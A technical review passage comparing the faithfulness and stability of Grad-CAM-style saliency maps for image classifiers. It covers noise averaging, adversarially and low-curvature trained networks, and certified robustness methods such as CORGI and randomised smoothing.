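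Buono and colleagues compared ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. For the insertion test, they revealed the pixels of 5,000 ImageNet photographs in order of brightness in the map and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, where higher is better. They also measured maximum sensitivity, where lower is better. These are results for VGG-16, with running times as multiples of Grad-CAM's:

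| Method | Insertion | Maximum sensitivity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.192 | 1 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0.51 | 20 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 1.00 | 26 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.57 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.194 | 19 |

Expected Grad-CAM had the best insertion score on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.87, barely above Grad-CAM's 0.86, as we would expect if that network's gradients were already reliable. Expected Grad-CAM was more stable than Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but no more stable than Grad-CAM++, which needs only one backward pass.

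The sensitivity figures for some of the rival methods look wrong. Integrated Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Ablation-CAM are the only three methods with a sensitivity of exactly 1.00. Buono and colleagues report elsewhere that these three produced zero maps under infinitesimal perturbations, which would give exactly 1.00 if sensitivity is the change in the map divided by the size of the original map. But Ablation-CAM's weights are differences between scores, which change continuously with the image, so a tiny perturbation can't blank out its map. Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM also have identical results on seven of the eight measures in the main comparison. A software fault is a more likely explanation than real instability.

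On ResNet-50, the zero maps rule out HiResCAM but not Grad-CAM, although the two methods are equivalent at the layer Buono and colleagues chose. I would therefore use this study to compare Expected Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, but not to rank the other methods.

The paper's most dramatic result is hard to interpret. On VGG-16 and the small CIFAR-10 images, Expected Grad-CAM's infidelity was 4.7, compared with 1,592 for Grad-CAM. Infidelity compares a map's values with changes in the output, so multiplying the map by a constant changes the score. The more than 300-fold difference probably reflects the maps' scale more than which regions they highlight. On ImageNet, the values were much closer, at 4.99 and 8.12.

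Buono and colleagues also looked for saturation by dimming 25 photographs. The outputs of all three networks levelled off at low brightness, and the pattern of activations in the layer that Grad-CAM uses soon stopped changing too. Some of the flattening therefore happens below the head, where Grad-CAM takes no gradient. ResNet-50's head is linear up to the logits, so all of that network's flattening must happen below the head or in the softmax.

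### What later comparisons found

We can't tell which of these methods is more stable from Sarkar and colleagues' 2025 noise-robustness scores, because their tables are inconsistent. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method called ADAPT-CAM, has a more useful comparison of faithfulness. It reports insertion and deletion tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, with standard errors. Lower deletion scores are better.

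| Method | DenseNet-121: insertion | DenseNet-121: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.097 | 0.508 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.578 | 0.094 | 0.506 | 0.122 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.510 | 0.127 | 0.430 | 0.136 |
| Score-CAM | 0.471 | 0.233 | 0.523 | 0.116 |
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.582 | 0.089 | 0.530 | 0.084 |

The standard errors are 0.010 to 0.013 for insertion and 0.004 to 0.010 for deletion. Score-CAM does slightly better than Grad-CAM on insertion with ResNet-50 and worse on the other three measures. Grad-CAM++ is clearly better than Grad-CAM on only one of the four.

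Smoothing made Grad-CAM++ worse on all four measures. Buono and colleagues had found the same on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, so the two studies agree across four networks. A likely reason is that the noise changes what the network detects, so the averaged gradient describes the noisy images better than the original photograph.

ADAPT-CAM has the best mean on every measure in the table, but its margin over the best rival is small. Its lead is much larger in another test, in which Sahar and colleagues used the maps as masks. The class probability on ResNet-50 fell by an average of 19.1% with ADAPT-CAM's maps, compared with 54.1% with Grad-CAM's. Broad maps tend to do better on this test because they leave more of the photograph visible.

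Their vision transformer tests include ViT-B/16, with feature maps made from the patch tokens in the last block's output. In the standard model, the gradients with respect to those tokens are zero, so the results for gradient-based methods can't come from the set-up as described.

#### Second derivatives

ADAPT-CAM also uses second derivatives to judge how far to trust each gradient. For each feature map it computes E, the sum of the squared gradients, and Q, which combines the activations with a measure of how fast the gradients are changing. The weight includes the factor

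(E / (E + λQ))^p

with λ and p estimated for each image. A feature map loses influence if its gradient changes quickly, which directly addresses the worry about local gradients.

It works less well for ReLU heads, which have no curvature between switching points. In the two-cell example, Q is zero just before and just after the jump, so the factor does not indicate that a jump is near. Sahar and colleagues differentiate the class probability, and on a ResNet the curvature they measure comes from the softmax.

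Eshghi and colleagues describe two other second-order methods. SSG-CAM smooths second-order gradients and combines several layers. Cai's ShapleyCAM uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to get closer to Shapley values. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet guarantees causal faithfulness, high resolution and low compute use together, and they warn against ranking methods by results from different test protocols.

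### Does averaging explain a different network?

One objection to noise averaging is that it explains a network nobody is using. The average of the gradients over noisy copies is exactly the gradient of the average score:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad is thus a plain gradient map for a smoothed network, which scores an image by averaging the original network's scores over noisy copies. In the example with the maximum head and s = 0.2, the smoothed score is 2.07, while the original score is 2. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the drawback more mildly, as slightly less precise local attributions in exchange for much clearer maps. The objection applies even more directly to NoiseGrad, a method in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), because it adds noise to the network's weights.

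Whether averaging improves the map depends on why the original was unstable. With the maximum head, what the score depended on hardly changed, and averaging removed a misleading jump. But in the ear-and-tail network, the score depends only on the ear when the brightness is above a threshold, and only on the tail when it is below. If noise pushes half of the copies across that threshold, averaging gives both photographs the same incorrect map, (1, 1).

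The averaged map would still be a fair summary of how the network treats photographs like these two. A developer who wants to know what a classifier generally relies on may prefer it, but someone disputing the decision about one photograph needs the unsmoothed network. Smoothing the classifier itself and using the smoothed version for predictions too would remove the mismatch and make it possible to prove guarantees.

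### Images unlike the training data

Averaging and masking methods run the network on kinds of pictures it wasn't trained to handle. SmoothGrad adds strong noise, at 10–20% of the brightness range, which can push pixel values outside the valid range. For a pure black or white pixel, this happens half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends keeping each noisy copy within the valid range, which avoids impossible pixel values, but the copies are still grainy.

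Black baselines and masks have similar problems. The network may respond to the outline of a mask or the darkness of a dimmed photograph, and the explanation then includes that response. A black baseline also treats black as the absence of information. In pixel-level integrated gradients, a black ball on a white background gets no credit because its pixels match the baseline.

Buono and colleagues used real photographs as references to keep the intermediate images closer to the training data. But each intermediate image is a blend of two photographs, which looks like a double exposure. Their formula also needs the activations for the image made by subtracting one photograph from the other, and that image looks even less like a photograph.

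Any method that measures the effect of removing something must put something else in its place, and no replacement is neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that researchers report the reference, the path and the type of perturbation along with the heatmap. Grad-CAM needs none of these, since it runs the network only on the actual photograph. This is a good reason not to average or replace its gradients when the network has CAM's head.

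For other networks, a user can at least record the predictions for the noisy or dimmed copies. If most of them no longer get the original class, the averaged map mainly describes how the network handles damaged pictures, and the user should reduce the noise or choose a different baseline.

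## Can stability be trained into a network or proved?

Averaging changes the explanation but not the network. Another option is to train the network so that its ordinary gradients vary less between similar images. Researchers have also tried to prove limits on how much a map can change. Such a proof covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whereas a search that finds no harmful perturbation may have been too weak to find one.

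### Why lower curvature makes gradients steadier

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the link between curvature and stability for a network with a single layer. It computes a weighted sum of the input values, z = w · x, and applies a smooth activation function H:

f(x) = H(w · x)

The gradient is H′(z) w, the slope of H at z times the list of weights. For a nearby image x′ with sum z′, the gradient has changed by

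|H′(z′) − H′(z)| · ‖w‖

The slope can change by at most the largest second derivative of H times the distance between z and z′, and that distance is at most ‖w‖ · ‖x′ − x‖. Together these give

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative of softplus is at most b/4, where b sets how sharply the function bends. With ‖w‖ = 2 and a step of 0.01, the bound on the change in the gradient is 0.01 for b = 1 and 1 for b = 100. In the sharper network, the gradient can actually change by 0.92, nearly half its maximum possible length of 2.

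The derivation gives a reason to expect smoother networks to have steadier gradients, but it doesn't predict what a particular training method will do. Its bound doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks. As in the single-sum model of Ghorbani and colleagues, a perturbation changes only the strength of the map, not where it is bright.

For integrated gradients, Bhusal and colleagues get a bound with two terms, one of which depends on curvature. The other remains even if H is linear, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the image's distance from the baseline, which changes with the image. Grad-CAM similarly multiplies its channel weights by activations, so low curvature in the head limits how much the gradient changes but not how much the features change.

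### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the perturbed images. Bhusal and colleagues compared versions of each network with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs every feature map with a 3 × 3 filter, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals.

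They used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The training perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 0.1 on the first two datasets and by up to 1/255 on ImageNette. For 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly, they measured:

- *sparsity*, which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a few pixels hold all the heat;
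- *relative output stability* (ROS), the largest relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, over perturbations that keep the predicted class. Lower is better.

These are the results for plain gradient maps:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial + smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
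| Fashion-MNIST: ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and the ROS worse. Smoothing partly restored the ROS, but the ordinary network still had the best ROS on all three datasets.

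ROS may be worse because the logits moved less, rather than because the maps moved more. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training teaches a network to keep its outputs steady. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. If training reduces these changes to 8% and 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.4 even though the map changes less.

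A second test is consistent with this interpretation. Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction unchanged and compared the maps by structural similarity. Adversarial training improved the similarity on every dataset, and smoothing improved it further, most clearly on ImageNette. However, structural similarity gives higher scores to mostly dark maps, so part of the gain may come from sparsity.

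The benefit of smoothing is also hard to separate from chance. The researchers tried a mean filter in place of the Gaussian one. By the paper's formula, the Gaussian filter for a 224-pixel image has a standard deviation of about 34 cells in a window only 3 cells wide, so it is practically a mean filter too. Yet the two filters gave an ROS of 2.77 and 2.52 on ImageNette. If the code follows the formula, that gap of 0.25 comes from differences between training runs, and it is more than twice the 0.11 gain from smoothing.

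Faithfulness held up reasonably well on a test that removes the most important pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring ones, where a higher score is better. Between the ordinary and the smoothed adversarial network, the score for plain gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette. The score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the smoothed network the most comprehensible. On a five-point scale, agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.14 for the smoothed one. Trust rose even though the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in the study.

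### Low curvature without a large loss of accuracy

An older approach reduces curvature directly. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the size of the second derivatives by the size of the gradient, because doubling a function doubles both without making it any less linear. If C is this normalised curvature, a small step δ changes the gradient by roughly

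‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≲ C · ‖δ‖

Their networks replace ReLU with a shifted softplus whose sharpness the network learns during training, while a penalty pushes the sharpness down. They also limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 gave these averages:

| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
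|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270.9 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 69.5 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Low-curvature + penalty on gradient size | 25.3 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Softplus + weight decay | 70.4 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Adversarial | 63.8 | 77.0% | 500 |

Combining softplus with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced curvature as much as the more elaborate low-curvature network did, without taking more time or lowering accuracy.

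Srinivas and colleagues report that gradients became about ten times steadier under random noise. The largest noise they tried had a length of 0.1. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, that averages less than half a brightness step per value if the values run from 0 to 1, so we can't conclude from this result that gradients would also be steadier under visible grain.

The size of the perturbation also explains why adversarial training lowered the 2022 networks' accuracy by only half a percentage point, compared with ten points on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 study. A network loses more accuracy when it must withstand larger changes. The 2022 networks were trained against perturbations of length 0.1, while a change of 0.1 in every value of a CIFAR image has a length of about 5.5.

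Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, also put the stability of the map itself into the training objective. On MNIST, they found that this made gradient maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy. MNIST digits are easy to classify, however, so the small effect on accuracy may not carry over to harder datasets.

### What training does for Grad-CAM

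All these stability measurements concern gradients with respect to pixels. Bhusal and colleagues tested only this kind of explanation, and they say it is unclear whether their findings extend to others. For Grad-CAM, training would have to stabilize the channel weights, the feature maps, or both.

The bound on relative gradient change holds for any smooth function, so it applies to the network's head as a function of the feature maps. Low curvature in the fully connected layers of a VGG-16 would therefore make its channel weights more stable. In a ResNet with CAM's head, the weights are already constant, so lowering the head's curvature would not help.

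Adversarial training should help stabilise the feature maps, because a network can hardly keep its outputs steady if its last features change wildly. But the training objective constrains only the outputs, so it doesn't penalise a shift in the heatmap's bright area that leaves the score unchanged.

The best evidence on Grad-CAM comes from a study of how well its maps locate the labelled object, not how much they change when the input does. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared five ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Adversarial training significantly improved how well pixel-gradient maps located the object. It made no significant difference for CAM and Grad-CAM, and most of the maps looked similar for both kinds of network. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy, from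 76.15% to 56.25% for ResNet-50 and from 77.14% to 66.12% for DenseNet-161.

We would expect this if adversarial training mainly removes fine noise from pixel gradients, since a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map never contained that noise. A user who chooses adversarial training to get better-located Grad-CAM maps would lose as much as 20 points of accuracy with no measurable improvement in location. Nourelahi and colleagues did not test whether the maps become steadier. Sarkar and colleagues published scores for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but these duplicate the ordinary network's scores, so they don't answer this either.

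Adversarial training gave mixed results on medical images. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 skin-lesion photographs with perturbations of various sizes. Pixel-gradient maps became visibly sharper and concentrated on the lesion. In the Grad-CAM examples, only the network trained with perturbations of size 1.5 highlighted just the lesion, while the other robust networks also highlighted the surrounding skin. Margeloiu and colleagues judged all the maps by eye and did not perturb the images to see whether the maps changed.

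They also found that networks trained identically except for the random seed gave noticeably different gradient maps for the same photograph. Retraining a classifier to get steadier maps therefore produces a different classifier, whose maps explain the old one only if the two happen to work alike. As with noise averaging, the mismatch disappears only if the new network also makes the predictions.

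### A certificate for CAM

Training reduces how much a map typically changes but doesn't guarantee a limit. Gu and colleagues developed a method called CORGI that does guarantee one, for networks with the final layers that CAM requires.

The first step uses an existing tool, CNN-Cert, which takes an image and a size δ and calculates limits for every activation. If no pixel value changes by more than δ, the activation A^k_ij must stay between a lower limit l^k_ij and an upper limit u^k_ij. Since CAM's weights are fixed, the lowest possible value of a map cell combines the lower limits of feature maps with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights:

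L_ij = Σ_(w_k > 0) w_k l^k_ij + Σ_(w_k < 0) w_k u^k_ij

Swapping l and u gives the highest possible value, U_ij. Suppose a cell has two feature maps, with weights 1 and −0.5. If the first activation stays between 3.8 and 4.2 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, then the lowest possible value is L = 3.8 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 3.25 and the highest is U = 4.2 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.75.

The second step compares cells. Take a map with four of them:

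| Cell | Original value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| b | 3.15 | 2.90 | 3.40 |
| c | 3.05 | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| d | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Cell a is the brightest, but the limits don't guarantee that it stays the brightest, because b could rise to 3.40 while a falls to 3.25. Cell c could also overtake a, but d can't. Cell a therefore stays among the three brightest under any perturbation within δ.

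In general, the k brightest cells of the original map stay within the top k₂ if the lowest of their lower limits is at least as high as the (k₂ − k + 1)-th highest upper limit among the other cells. At most k₂ − k other cells can then rank above any of them. If k₂ = k, the same cells are guaranteed to stay on top, though their order may change. CORGI tries different values of δ to find the certified radius, which is the largest δ for which the condition holds.

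For the "no entry" sign from the attack tests, the certified radius for the 15 brightest cells was 0.0009, which was also the smallest perturbation in those tests. Across the 200 signs, the smallest successful attack was a median of 4.7 times the certified radius for "priority road" signs and 5.0 times for "no entry" signs, after Gu and colleagues left out nine signs with unusually large gaps. The smallest perturbation that changes the top 15 lies between these two values, because the attack may have missed a smaller one and the limits behind the certified radius are cautious. They assume that every feature map reaches its worst value at once, which may be impossible for any single image.

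Letting k₂ slightly exceed k increased the certified radius considerably, and raising k₂ further helped less. This makes sense if near ties at the cut-off are common.

The method took about a minute per image even for this small network, whose convolutional layers have only 8 or 16 filters each. Gu and colleagues say it performs well only on small networks, because the available limits become too loose for large ones. They also proved a version that calculates the certified radius by dividing the difference between two cells by the fastest rate at which that difference can change near the image. If training halved that rate, the radius would double. They gave no measurements for this version because methods of estimating the rate were either loose or slow.

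CORGI covers CAM, and Gu and colleagues left Grad-CAM for future work. On a network with CAM's head, the two maps differ only by a constant factor and the final ReLU, so CORGI's limits also apply to Grad-CAM. With a non-linear head, the channel weights can vary with the input, so they need limits too. For example, if an activation stays between 3.8 and 4.2 and its weight is fixed at 0.5, the product stays between 1.90 and 2.10. If the weight can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, the product can range from 1.52 to 2.52. This range is five times as wide, so the certified radius would shrink.

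### Voting over noisy copies

Anani and colleagues avoid the need for limits inside the network. Their method, randomised smoothing, needs only the finished maps, so it works for Grad-CAM on networks of any size:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and compute the map.
2. Label the brightest K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and count the labels for each pixel.
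4. Certify a pixel's label if its probability under the noise exceeds a threshold τ, with 99.9% confidence. Otherwise abstain.

A certified label holds for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the paper's standard settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 and R is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

The formula works because perturbing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small relative to σ, the old and new distributions of copies largely overlap, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, a shift of length R lowers a label's probability from 75% to exactly 50%. With any shorter shift, the label keeps its majority, but its probability may still fall below the 75% threshold. A new run on the perturbed image could therefore abstain on a pixel that the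 first run certified.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness step in only about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Ghorbani and colleagues used perturbations of 8 brightness steps per value, which can be about 120 times this radius. The guarantee covers changes too small to see, but it applies to a map that summarises very grainy copies of the image, with noise that has a standard deviation of 38 brightness steps.

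Raising σ or τ increases the radius, but more noise makes the maps less consistent, so the method abstains more often. A higher τ requires more agreement among the copies, and with 100 copies even a unanimous vote shows, at 99.9% confidence, only that the probability exceeds about 0.93. This is why Anani and colleagues could certify nothing at τ = 0.95.

An abstention is useful information. In the two-cell example with the maximum head, noise ten times as large as the gap puts the left side ahead in only 54% of the copies. The method would therefore abstain on both cells, whereas a single Grad-CAM map would show all the heat on one side.

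#### How Grad-CAM compared

The comparison of 12 methods used 100 photographs, chosen because ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified them confidently. It measured the share of pixels with a certified label. To test localisation, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the correct quarter. A random map would score 25%.

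At the last layer of ResNet-18, Grad-CAM was robust, but Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, plain gradients and guided backpropagation all had more certified pixels. Grad-CAM and CAM had the best localisation of the activation-based methods. They were the only ones that stayed above chance as the radius grew, and they scored almost perfectly when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important.

Grad-CAM did badly when Anani and colleagues applied it at the input, the extreme case in which pixels replace the feature maps and the head is the entire network. Its localisation was close to chance, and deleting the pixels certified as important lowered the network's confidence less than for any other method. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM and its relatives also performed poorly at the final layer, where the researchers used the patch tokens, which have no effect on the score in a standard model.

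### Certified maps that explain little

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels at ResNet-18's last layer, but their localisation was no better than chance. Anani and colleagues describe these maps as nearly constant grid patterns, which is consistent with ResNet-18's linear head having a gradient that barely depends on the photograph.

The share of certified pixels can also be high when no pixels are certified as important. With K set to 10%, up to 90% of the pixels can be certified as unimportant, even if noise keeps changing which pixels are brightest. A user should therefore check the pixels certified as important separately.

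Interval limits like CORGI's can also certify a wrong map as stable. In the earlier network, the Grad-CAM map was (1, 3) even though the head ignored the right-hand cell. The channel weight is fixed at ½, so if a perturbation changes each activation by at most 2, the right-hand cell of the map can fall no lower than 2 and the left-hand cell can rise no higher than 2. The proof would then guarantee that the right-hand cell stays at least as bright as the left.
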